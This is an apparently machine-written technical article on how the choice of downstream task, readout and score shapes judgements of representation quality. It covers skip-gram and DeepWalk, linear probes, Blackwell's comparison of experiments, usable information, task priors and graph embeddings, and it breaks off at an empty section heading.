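# How the downstream task shapes judgements of learned representation quality, from graph embeddings to language model probes

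## Representations, tasks and the readouts between them

A learned representation is a vector (a list of numbers) that a trained system computes for an input such as a word, a text or a person in a social network. A program can do little with the word "tea" as a string of letters, but it can measure how far the word's vector lies from those of other words, and use the vector as data in ordinary statistical methods. Machine learning researchers therefore build systems that turn inputs into vectors, and then use the vectors for a downstream task, such as sorting documents by topic or predicting which proteins interact. When people say that one representation is better than another, they usually mean that it gave better results on some downstream task, and the ranking can change if the task does.

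Embeddings are vectors that a system produces for another program or user. Activations are vectors that a model computes at its layers while producing its own output, and they normally feed into the next layer. Researchers test both in much the same way, so it is tempting to apply a finding about one to the other.

### The five parts of an evaluation

Every such test has an input, a learned vector, a readout, a target and a score. The readout is the procedure that turns the vector into an answer. The target is the right answer. The score summarizes how well the answers match the targets over many test inputs.

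In *DeepWalk*, for example, Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014) used a network of 10,312 bloggers with 333,983 connections among them. The input is one blogger, known to the system only by their place in the network. The training method, also called DeepWalk, gives that blogger a vector of 128 numbers. The readout is logistic regression. For each topic, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts it into a probability that the blogger writes about the topic. The target is the set of topics, out of 39, that the blogger chose. The researchers fitted the weights on a random portion of the labelled bloggers, scored the predictions on the rest, repeated this ten times and averaged the scores.

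The final score depends on the readout and the data as well as the vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, where $g$ is the readout, $f$ the model that computes the vectors, $D_O$ the data used to train that model, and $D_P$ the labelled data used to train and test the readout. To attribute a high score to the vectors, one has to compare it with the score of other vectors under the same readout, labelled data and scoring method.

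### How training produces an embedding

Skip-gram is a good method to know in detail, because it is simple and because it works on words and graphs alike. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe the version for words. A window slides along a text. At each position there is a centre word, and the system has to predict the words that stand within a few places of it on either side. Every word $w$ has two vectors: $v_w$ for when it is the centre word and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour. The predicted probability of finding word $o$ near word $i$ is

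$$p(o \mid i) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{w} \exp(v'_w \cdot v_i)}$$

The dot in the formula is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Training starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them in small steps to raise the average logarithm of this probability over the whole text.

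The trouble is the sum in the denominator, which runs over the entire vocabulary, often $10^5$ to $10^7$ words, at every step. Mikolov and colleagues offer a shortcut, negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the system draws $k$ random words $n_1, \dots, n_k$ and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones, by maximising

$$\log \sigma(v'_o \cdot v_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_j} \cdot v_i)$$

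where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step moves the centre word's vector towards the vector of its real neighbour and away from those of the random words. They suggest a $k$ of 5 to 20 for small datasets and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones.

For example, "tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink", so training moves their vectors towards the same neighbour vectors, and they end up close to each other. This can happen even if the two words rarely appear side by side, and it requires no labels marking them as drinks.

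Using the same method on a graph (a set of nodes with edges between them) requires a substitute for sentences. Perozzi and colleagues use random walks, which are sequences of nodes produced by starting at one node and repeatedly stepping to a random neighbour. They start 80 walks at every node and treat nodes within ten steps of each other on a walk like nearby words in a sentence. Their version replaces the big sum with a different shortcut, which arranges the nodes in a binary tree. The output fits the usual definition of a node embedding, which *Graph Representation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives as a map from each node to a vector with far fewer entries than the graph has nodes. Here, each vector has 128 entries and the graph has 10,312 nodes.

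*A Comparative Study for Unsupervised Network Representation Learning* (Khosla, Setty and Anand, 2019) calls the two vectors learned for each node its source and context vectors. Training brings a node's source vector close to the context vectors of its neighbours, so comparing a source vector with a context vector indicates whether two nodes occur together. Two source vectors become close only indirectly, when their nodes share neighbours, so comparing them indicates whether the nodes have similar neighbours. DeepWalk learns both kinds of vector but outputs only the source vectors, so anyone who later uses them to predict direct connections must rely on the indirect evidence of shared neighbours.

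This training uses no topic labels. Perozzi and colleagues count that as an advantage, since the same vectors can then serve several tasks. But predicting neighbours is also a task, and training doesn't push a fact about a blogger into the vector unless that fact helps predict the blogger's neighbours.

### Activations in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It first looks up a vector for each token in a table, as skip-gram does. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs a new vector for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. Each vector that a layer outputs is an activation, such as the vector for the seventh token after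 the twelfth layer.

Skip-gram gives each word a single fixed vector, so the "bow" of a ship and the "bow" that goes with arrows share one (the example is from Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*). A language model's activation for "bow" depends on the text that came before, so "the ship's bow" and "the archer's bow" lead to different vectors at that word. The model also produces a new vector at every layer, so anyone evaluating "the model's representation" of a word first has to choose which vector to use.

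### Four tasks and four scores

In node classification, the readout takes one node's vector and returns that node's label or labels. Makarov et al. (*Survey on graph embeddings and their applications to machine learning problems*, 2021) define the task as filling in missing labels in a graph where some labels are known. The labels can be blog topics or, as in *node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016), the functions of proteins in a network of interacting proteins.

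Link prediction is the task of deciding whether an edge joins two nodes, so the readout takes a pair of vectors. It can compute their dot product or, as Grover and Leskovec do, merge them into one vector with a simple operation, such as multiplying them entry by entry, and give the result to a classifier. For a test, researchers typically hide some edges before training and mix them with pairs that have no edge. In a knowledge graph, every edge carries a named relation (Paris, *capital of*, France). There, the readout usually takes one end and the relation instead, and ranks candidates for the other end.

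Retrieval means finding the items in a collection that best match a query. The readout takes the query's vector and the items' vectors and ranks the items by similarity to the query. It usually measures similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. This readout has no weights to fit. Mikolov and colleagues use the same kind of readout to test word vectors on analogies. For example, they subtract the vector for "Germany" from the vector for "Berlin", add the vector for "France", and count the answer as correct if the nearest word other than these three is "Paris". Wang and colleagues class the analogy test as intrinsic evaluation, which judges vectors by their geometry, whereas extrinsic evaluation judges them by the results when they are used as input to a downstream task.

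A probe is a readout that takes an activation and returns the value of a property the researcher chose in advance. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced a version for image networks that computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and softmax turns the resulting numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. For language models, *LPASS* (2025) describes the typical setup as one such probe after each layer, and gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of a property. Mathematically, this is nearly the same as classifying bloggers, but the purpose is different. Someone may want to know the bloggers' topics, but a probe for the number of lines is used to learn about the model, since nobody needs a language model to count them.

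Four scores cover most of these tasks:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the readout gives the right answer.
- Micro-F1 pools the yes-or-no decisions for all labels and equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts the labels correctly assigned, $FP$ those wrongly assigned and $FN$ those missed.
- AUROC is the chance that the readout's score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing.
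- Hits@10 is the share of test questions for which the right answer is among the ten highest-ranked candidates.

Different metrics can give the same readout very different scores. If one pair of nodes in a thousand has an edge, a readout that always answers "no edge" has an accuracy of 99.9%, an F1 of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Hits@10 also depends on the number of candidates. Random guessing scores 50% with twenty candidates and 0.1% with ten thousand.

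### Why the vectors stay frozen

During evaluation, researchers train the readout's weights and keep the vectors fixed. If the vectors changed too, a poor representation could become a good one during training, and the score would describe the new vectors instead of the original ones. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and they block the probe's training signal from reaching the model. Embeddings also need to stay fixed so that researchers can say the *same* representation did well on one task and badly on another.

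Testing a frozen representation doesn't show how well the system would do if someone trained all of it further on the new task, as many practitioners would. The readout is still trained, and one with enough weights can memorise its training examples and score well with little help from the vectors. Researchers check for this problem with control tasks.

### Three questions about quality

The question "Is this a good representation?" can mean at least three things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature of neuroscience, philosophy and computer science by which meaning a researcher has in mind.

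One is whether the vector contains the information, in the sense that it varies with the target in some reliable way. This is a low bar. Tree rings contain information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, and no cognitive system is needed for that. It is also a bar that favours doing nothing. Let $T$ be the target, $X$ the input and $H$ a vector computed from $X$ alone, and write $I$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

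$$I(T;H) \le I(T;X)$$

No representation can contain more information about the target than the raw input did, so learning representations would be pointless if information content were all that mattered. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion shown as a photograph and as a hex dump (the bytes of a file printed as digits and letters). The hex dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

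The next question is whether a simple readout, usually a linear one like the weighted sums above, can extract the information. A property is decodable if a stated readout can predict it better than chance. The readout must be stated because a property may be decodable with one readout and not with another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. Similarly, if a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't reach. Usable information measures how much a stated family of readouts can extract. Even a decodable property may be irrelevant to the task. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to a rat trying to get through a maze, however easy it is to decode, but it becomes relevant once the rat looks for a place to climb out.

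A probe's score can't show whether the system that made the vector relies on the information. As Belinkov explains, the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the model's own task plays no part in the score. The score shows that the activations correlate with the property, but the model might predict its next token in exactly the same way without that property. Some philosophers define representation so that it requires reliance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023), on which an activation pattern represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task. To test for use in this sense, one has to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as one would expect from the property. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, is one way to make such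 a change.

Which of these questions matters depends on what the vectors are for. Baker and colleagues note that reusing a trained model's vectors in another domain requires only that they contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it. That is enough for a company that buys embeddings for its search engine. Someone explaining why a language model gave a particular answer also needs to know whether the model used the information, because a property may be perfectly decodable from the activations and have had no part in producing the answer.

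## When one representation is better than another for every task

Sometimes one representation is at least as good as another for every task. If one vector is a copy of another with some entries deleted, someone who can use the full vector freely has no reason to prefer the shortened one. Around 1950, the statistician David Blackwell began to work out when such a task-independent ranking exists. Few pairs can be ranked this way, and the raw input always ranks first. The rankings people care about in practice must therefore come from limits on how much a vector can hold or on what a readout can do with it.

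Four points in the plane are enough to illustrate most of this:

$$a=(3,\,0.3),\quad b=(3,\,-0.3),\quad c=(-3,\,0.3),\quad d=(-3,\,-0.3)$$

Suppose a system computes these vectors for four equally likely inputs. The inputs can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split is a possible task. The sign of the first coordinate separates {a,b} from {c,d}, and the sign of the second separates {a,c} from {b,d}. Separating {a,d} from {b,c} requires checking whether the two signs agree.

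### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied "experiments", meaning observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. A representation fits this description, with the input (or whatever fact about it matters) as the state and the vector as the observation. A decision problem adds a set of actions and a payoff for each action in each state. Someone sees the vector, chooses an action and receives the payoff. Classifying an input, ranking candidates and reporting a probability are all decision problems.

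Call B a garbling of A if one can produce B from A by a process, possibly random, that never looks at the state. In symbols, there must be probabilities $\lambda(j \mid i)$ such that

$$P(B=j \mid s) = \sum_i \lambda(j \mid i)\,P(A=i \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

By Blackwell's theorem, representation A serves every decision problem at least as well as representation B exactly when B is a garbling of A, meaning that B can be produced from A, possibly with added randomness, without further access to the original data. Adding noise to a vector, rounding it and deleting an entry are all garblings.

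One direction is easy, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can garble it to get a substitute for B and then act as they would have acted on B, so A can't do worse than B.

The converse is harder. In 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for problems with two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short modern argument. Suppose that B is not a garbling of A, and let the available actions be to announce one of B's signals. Each rule for acting on A gives a list of the probabilities of each action in each state. These lists form a convex set, because choosing between two rules at random gives a mixture of their lists.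 Someone who has B can announce the signal they see, and the resulting list lies outside the set, since otherwise B would be a garbling of A. A hyperplane must then separate that list from the set. Its coefficients, one for each pair of state and action, form a payoff table. With those payoffs and equally likely states, B gives a higher expected payoff than A.

### Most pairs have no winner

In the four-point example, the first coordinate alone is a garbling of the full vector, so the full vector is at least as good for every task. But the two coordinates can't be ranked against each other, even though each carries exactly one bit about which of the four inputs occurred. The first separates {a,b} from {c,d} but is useless for separating {a,c} from {b,d}, and the reverse is true of the second. The order is therefore only partial. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points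 out that even when the order ranks A above B, it doesn't show whether the difference is large or trivial.

Comparing mutual information can't settle the undecided cases, because a signal with more of it can still be less useful for a particular task. Rauh and colleagues give an example in which a state takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One signal carries about 0.31 bits about the state and another about 0.66 bits. An agent earns 1 for picking the right action in state 1 or state 2, and nothing in state 0 whatever they do. On average the agent earns 1/2 with the first signal and only 3/8 with the second. Much of the second signal's information is about whether the state is 0, which doesn't help the agent in this problem. The second signal carries at least as much mutual information as the first under any probabilities of the states, yet there is still a decision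 problem in which the agent does better with the first.

### The raw input is never worse

Any representation computed from the input alone is a garbling of the input, meaning a function of it, possibly with added noise. The data processing inequality implies that such a representation has no more mutual information with the target than the input has. Blackwell's theorem implies that the best expected payoff or score achievable from the representation is also no better than the best achievable from the input, whatever the task.

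van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *A Theory of Feature Learning*, apply the theorem to learned features. Their "feature gap" is the lowest expected loss achievable from the features minus the lowest achievable from the raw input. The gap is never negative. They then ask which features keep it small for all labels and all losses at once, and the answer is strict. The gap stays below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible loss, on every task, exactly when someone could reconstruct the input from the features with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The condition relaxes if the only tasks of interest are those where acting on a nearby input costs little. Approximate reconstruction is then enough.

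Being good for every task, in this sense, therefore means being reversible. The full vectors in the four-point example are reversible because each identifies its input. A list of arbitrary serial numbers is also reversible, as is an encrypted file for someone with unlimited computing power, so all three tie for first place with the raw input.

A representation has to keep less information if it only serves one task. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, works out the minimum for a given task and loss. Suppose two inputs have probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 of belonging to the positive class. If the score only counts correct classifications, the best answer is "positive" for both, so a representation may merge them. If the score is log loss, which penalises a wrong probability, merging them worsens the score. The information a representation must keep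 therefore depends on the score as well as the label. Even with both fixed, this minimum doesn't rank the representations that keep enough information, which always include the raw input and every reversible scrambling of it.

### Limits on what the vector can hold

One way to rank representations is to limit how many bits the vector can use. In the four-point example, a designer limited to one bit can store the sign of either coordinate but not both. The better choice depends on which task people will use the vector for more often. With two bits, the designer can store both signs and no longer has to choose between the tasks.

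Stiles and Wornell (2026), in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, study this trade-off with no restriction on the readout. They cap the mutual information between input and representation at $R$ bits and compare a "specialist" training objective, which keeps only a few directions of the input, with a "generalist", which keeps a little of everything. If the specialist's directions matter more than average for the later tasks, it does better at small budgets, because each bit carries more of what those tasks need. If it also leaves out something the tasks need, it does worse at large budgets, because extra bits can't restore what it dropped. They found such crossovers both in the theory and in compressed features of face photographs.

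The best order of priorities can reverse as the bit budget grows. In one example, a common task needs moderate precision, and a rare one, arising once in 256 times, benefits from much finer precision. At 8 bits, the best representation gives all its bits to the common task, but at 32 bits it gives more to the rare task than to the common one. Any training objective built around a single fixed Gaussian target ranks the two tasks the same way at both budgets, and at one of those budgets its loss is more than 5.67 times the optimum. This is an extreme case. When every task has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most 2, a fixed objective based on the average of the tasks stays within 16% of the optimum at every budget.

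### Limits on the readout: usable information

The other kind of limit applies to the readout, and it can separate vectors that are all reversible. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned it into a measure. They begin with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of readouts that someone is able or willing to use. Each readout $f$ takes a vector $x$ and returns a probability $f[x](y)$ for every possible answer $y$. The family must include the option of ignoring the vector, so that receiving one can never hurt. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average log loss in the family:

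$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

Write $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the same quantity when the readout receives no vector. Usable information is the improvement:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it is the variance in the target that linear regression explains, which equals $R^2$ times the target's total variance. Mutual information and explained variance therefore differ only in the readouts they allow.

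Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting an intercepted message does not change its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it raises the usable information from almost none to a large amount for readouts that process ordinary language.

The same thing happens with the four points. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be logistic regression on the two coordinates, and take the task {a,d} against {b,c}. Since $a+d$ and $b+c$ are both zero, any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average over {a,d} as over {b,c}. The best the readout can do is answer "50%" every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. Now replace the first coordinate by the product of the two:

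$$a \to (0.9,\,0.3),\quad b \to (-0.9,\,-0.3),\quad c \to (-0.9,\,0.3),\quad d \to (0.9,\,-0.3)$$

The new first coordinate is positive for $a$ and $d$ and negative for $b$ and $c$. Logistic regression can now give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information was already 1 bit before this step, because the step is reversible.

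But the new vectors are worse for separating {a,b} from {c,d}. Since $a+b$ and $c+d$ are now both zero, the usable information for that task falls from 1 bit to 0. The old and new vectors are equivalent in Blackwell's order, but with a linear readout each is better than the other at one task.

Xu and colleagues describe such gains as violations of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because a feature only makes existing information more usable. The two accounts agree on the facts. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

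One can estimate usable information from a sample, a practical advantage over mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate between large vectors. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error for families of predictors that aren't too complex. For linear readouts, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ matters. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for a fixed encoding, enlarging a family of readouts can't widen the gap between the best readout in the family and the best possible one. If the family includes every readout, the gap vanishes and once again no encoding can beat the raw input. If logistic regression may also use the product of the two coordinates, the original four points already have 1 bit of usable information about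 {a,d} against {b,c}, so the processing step gains nothing there.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to training data. It introduces a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. The aim is to choose and transform data for training, whereas usable information concerns one target at a time.

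### What determines the loss of a linear probe

There is an exact formula for linear readouts with squared error. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, consider $N$ inputs with frozen vectors. The labels form a matrix $Y$ with one row per class and one column per input. Each column has a 1 in the row of that input's class and 0 elsewhere. The probe computes $Wx+b$ for each vector $x$, and its loss is the squared distance between these outputs and $Y$, divided by $N$.

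The best $b$ removes the averages, so one can centre the vectors and the labels at zero. The best $W$ then comes from ordinary least squares, which reproduces whatever part of the labels is a weighted sum of the features and misses the rest. The lowest loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\lVert Y_c \rVert^2 - \mathrm{Tr}(GK)\Big)$$

where $Y_c$ is the centred label matrix and $\lVert Y_c \rVert^2$ the sum of its squared entries, which the vectors don't affect. The matrix $G$ has a 1 for each pair of inputs with the same label and a 0 for every other pair. It is a graph that joins inputs of the same class. The matrix $K$, the kernel, is the least-squares projection: multiplying it by a list of $N$ numbers gives the part of the list that is a weighted sum of the centred features. The term $\mathrm{Tr}(GK)$ is simply the sum of $K$'s entries over all same-label pairs. A linear probe does well when the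 pairs that share a label are the pairs with large entries in the kernel.

With the first coordinate alone, the kernel has the entry 1/4 for two points on the same side and −1/4 for two points on opposite sides. The label term is 2 for each of the three tasks. Take {a,b} against {c,d}. There are eight same-label pairs, counting each point with itself and counting a,b and b,a separately. All eight have the entry 1/4, which adds up to 2, and the loss is $(2-2)/4=0$. For {a,c} against {b,d}, four entries are 1/4 and four are −1/4. They cancel, and the loss is 0.5, the same as for a probe that ignores the vectors. All the cases are:

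| Task | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} against {c,d} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {a,c} against {b,d} | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| {a,d} against {b,c} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second coordinate is ten times smaller than the first, but it does as well on its task as the first does on the other task. The kernel depends on the directions the features span, not on their sizes, because the probe can always compensate for a small feature with a large weight.

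That changes when the probe penalizes large weights, as many practical probes do. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, write the linear readout with an adjustable penalty on its weights. With a penalty of 1 on the squared weights and labels of +1 and −1, the readout's best outputs are ±0.9 for {a,b} against {c,d}, but only about ±0.08 for {a,c} against {b,d}. The signs are still right, but a little noise would obscure the smaller outputs. So the choice of penalty, which the phrase "a linear probe" leaves unspecified, can decide which properties look well represented.

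### The same vectors under a dot product

A readout with no weights at all depends on size even more. Suppose that the four points are nodes in a graph, and the true links are a–c and b–d. A common way to predict links is to rank pairs by their dot products:

$$a\cdot b = c\cdot d = 8.91,\qquad a\cdot c = b\cdot d = -8.91,\qquad a\cdot d = b\cdot c = -9.09$$

The two true links rank below a–b and c–d and above the other two pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. But the vectors do contain the information needed to find the links. If we multiply each pair's vectors entry by entry, as Grover and Leskovec do, the second product is 0.09 for both true links and −0.09 for the other four pairs. A linear readout of these products can put all its weight on the second one and find the links perfectly. The dot product is the special case in which both products have weight 1, so the large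 first coordinate outweighs the second.

Multiplying the second coordinate of every point by 20 is a reversible change, so the two versions are equivalent in Blackwell's order, and a linear probe without a penalty does equally well on both. But the change raises $a\cdot c$ and $b\cdot d$ to 27 and lowers $a\cdot b$ and $c\cdot d$ to −27, so the dot product now ranks the true links first. Someone who tested both versions by dot products would therefore call the original useless and the rescaled version perfect.

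### Averaging over every possible labelling

If each task gives its own ranking, one could try to be neutral by averaging over all tasks. With a linear probe it is possible to work out what this average rewards. Give each of the $N$ inputs a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, and write the labels as a column $y$. The part of the labels that the probe explains is $y^\top K y$, by the same least-squares argument as before. Independent fair labels have $\mathbb{E}[yy^\top]=I$, the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So

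$$\mathbb{E}[y^\top K y] = \mathrm{Tr}\big(K\,\mathbb{E}[yy^\top]\big) = \mathrm{Tr}(K) = \mathrm{rank}$$

The last step holds because $K$ is a projection, and the trace of a projection is the number of dimensions it projects onto. Here that is the rank of the centred features, the number left after discarding any that are weighted sums of the others. The total to be explained averages $N-1$, so the expected loss is $(N-1-\mathrm{rank})/N$.

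One can check this on the four points, which have sixteen labellings. Using both coordinates, the probe explains 4 units on each of the four labellings that match a coordinate, 2 on each of the eight where one point differs from the rest, and 0 on the remaining four. The average is $(16+16)/16 = 2$, which equals the rank. Either coordinate alone averages 1, so they score equally on this measure.

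Averaging over all possible labellings also fails to distinguish a trained representation from noise. DeepWalk's vectors for the 10,312 bloggers have 128 entries. If those entries are linearly independent, they explain on average 128/10,311, or about 1.2%, of the variance in a random labelling, and so would 128 columns of random numbers. The representation that scores highest on this average gives every input its own coordinate. A probe trained on it can fit any labelling of the training inputs but learns nothing about the labels of other inputs.

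The argument also holds for targets that aren't set by coin tosses. Harvey and colleagues average over any targets that have unit variance and are uncorrelated between different inputs. They use such averages to explain several popular scores of how similar two networks' representations are. Adding a penalty on the weights makes the average depend on the sizes of the features again. Their framework is connected to the participation ratio, a soft version of rank that measures how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions. For the four points it is about 1.02, although the rank is 2. With a penalty, some representations do score better on average than others of equal rank, but this is due to the penalty, since the tasks are as neutral as before.

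### Choosing which tasks count

Real tasks are not coin tosses. Two photographs of dogs are likelier to share a label than a dog and a lorry, whatever the labels are for. Patel and Balestriero build this into a probability distribution over tasks, which they call a task prior. They take a kernel $K$ that measures how similar the inputs are, usually computed from some existing model, and give each same-label graph $G$ a probability proportional to

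$$e^{\mathrm{Tr}(GK)/T}$$

Graphs that join similar inputs are more probable. The temperature $T$ controls by how much, and at very high temperatures all graphs become equally likely. Because the exponent is a sum over pairs, each pair shares a label independently of the others, with probability $\sigma(K_{ij}/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in skip-gram's negative sampling. The expected score of another model, with kernel $M$, is then

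$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Tr}(MG)\right] = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\sigma(K_{ij}/T)$$

A similar formula gives the variance, so one can estimate a model's average performance and its consistency across tasks without training any probes.

The shortcut makes two approximations. First, it treats pairs as independent, so a graph may join $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ but not $a$ to $c$, which no assignment of classes could produce. Sampling only real labellings is much harder, and Patel and Balestriero offer a fast approximate method for it. Second, their experiments use cosine similarities for $M$ instead of the exact formula's projection, so the score no longer equals a probe's loss. They report that the score correlates imperfectly with probe accuracy, and they leave open whether it is useful for language models.

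A more basic objection is that the prior itself favours some representations over others. The four points show how strong this preference can be. If $K$ is built from their cosine similarities and $T=1$, the probability that $a$ and $b$ share a label is 0.73, and for $a$ and $c$ it is 0.27. Under this prior, the first coordinate alone scores 3.67 and the second 0.03. If $K is instead built from the version with the second coordinate multiplied by 20, the first coordinate scores 0.68 and the second 3.01. Which coordinate scores higher therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units for one feature of the model that supplied the prior.

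Patel and Balestriero compared image models on 8,192 photographs, using a prior built from a network called EfficientNet-B5. An EfficientNet scored highest, ahead of more modern designs. They also found that a model's average score is generally higher when the prior comes from that same model, so the choice of prior may partly explain the result. When they trained probes for 33 models on sampled tasks, they found broadly the same trends, but they drew those tasks from the EfficientNet prior too. The agreement supports using the formula in place of training probes, but it isn't evidence that the prior resembles the tasks people actually have.

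The prior can also be based on something other than a trained model. Patel and Balestriero suggest declaring that edited copies of one image, such as crops, share a label, which replaces the model with an explicit assumption about which edits don't matter. *Contextures* (2025) avoids averaging over all labellings by defining a restricted class of "compatible" tasks for linear probes. A benchmark average is also a task prior, with all its weight on the tasks its designers picked. None of these choices is neutral, but a neutral one would be of little use. As the derivation for random labels shows, treating all labellings alike with an unpenalised linear probe leaves only the rank to compare.

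## Node classification and link prediction rank graph embeddings differently

Researchers usually compare graph embeddings on node classification and link prediction, and a method that does well at one may do badly at the other. This is partly because methods differ in which nodes they treat as neighbours during training. The design of the tests also affects the results, sometimes more than the embeddings do. DeepWalk, VERSE and HOPE illustrate both points.

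### Three definitions of a neighbour

DeepWalk treats two nodes as neighbours when they appear within ten steps of each other on a random walk. Let $d_i$ be the number of edges at node $i$, and $(P^r)_{ij}$ the probability that a walk from $i$ is at $j$ after $r$ steps. Khosla and colleagues give a formula for how much a pair of nodes counts in training. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{10}\Big(d_i\,(P^r)_{ij} + d_j\,(P^r)_{ji}\Big)$$

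All ten distances have the same weight, so the neighbourhood is broad. Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change the sum, so DeepWalk ignores the direction of edges even when its walks follow it. Perozzi and colleagues wanted to classify members of social networks and aimed for vectors that place members of the same community close together. A broad neighbourhood suits that aim, because two people can belong to the same community without being friends.

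Tsitsulin, Mottin and colleagues (2018), in *VERSE*, let the user choose a measure of similarity between nodes, and their method trains vectors to reproduce it. The default is personalized PageRank. A walk starts at node $i$, stops with probability $\alpha$ before each step, and the node where it stops counts as a neighbour. The probability of stopping at $j$ is

$$\alpha\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^h\,(P^h)_{ij}$$

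If the walk continues with probability 0.85 at each step, a distance of one step has 4.3 times the weight of a distance of ten steps, so nearby nodes matter more than they do in DeepWalk.

VERSE also differs in that it gives each node a single vector and trains the dot products of these vectors to match the probabilities above. A large dot product therefore means that a walk from one node often ends at the other, which is what a link predictor based on dot products needs. With DeepWalk's source vectors, a large dot product means that two nodes have similar neighbours, not that they are linked.

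The difference appears in a university database that Mara, Lijffijt and de Bie turned into a graph in *Benchmarking Network Embedding Models for Link Prediction* (2020). The graph's edges join students to courses, professors to courses and courses to rooms. Two students on the same courses have the same neighbours, but no edge joins two students. Ranking pairs by their number of common neighbours gives an AUROC of 0.370 on this graph, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

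Ou, Cui and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Transitivity Preserving Graph Embedding*, built HOPE for graphs whose edges have a direction, such as citations. If there is a path from $u$ to $v$, they argue, an edge from $u$ to $v$ is likelier, but an edge from $v$ to $u$ is not. In a social network and a citation network, they found that the more two-step paths led from one node to another, the more often a direct edge did too. The version of HOPE that Khosla and colleagues tested uses Katz proximity, which counts all paths from $i$ to $j$ and discounts the long ones:

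$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\ell}(A^{\ell})_{ij}$$

Here $(A^\ell)_{ij}$ is the number of paths from $i$ to $j$ with $\ell$ steps, and $\beta$ is a small positive number. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.3 and the only paths between nodes 1 and 6 are two paths from 1 to 6, each with two steps. The proximity from 1 to 6 is $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$, and the proximity from 6 to 1 is zero. HOPE gives every node a source vector and a target vector, and fits the dot product of $i$'s source vector and $j$'s target vector to the proximity from $i$ to $j$. Unlike DeepWalk and VERSE, it can therefore predict an edge in one direction but not the other. This helps with predicting citations, but probably not with classifying papers, since a paper tends both to cite and to be cited by work in its own field.

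### The 2019 comparison

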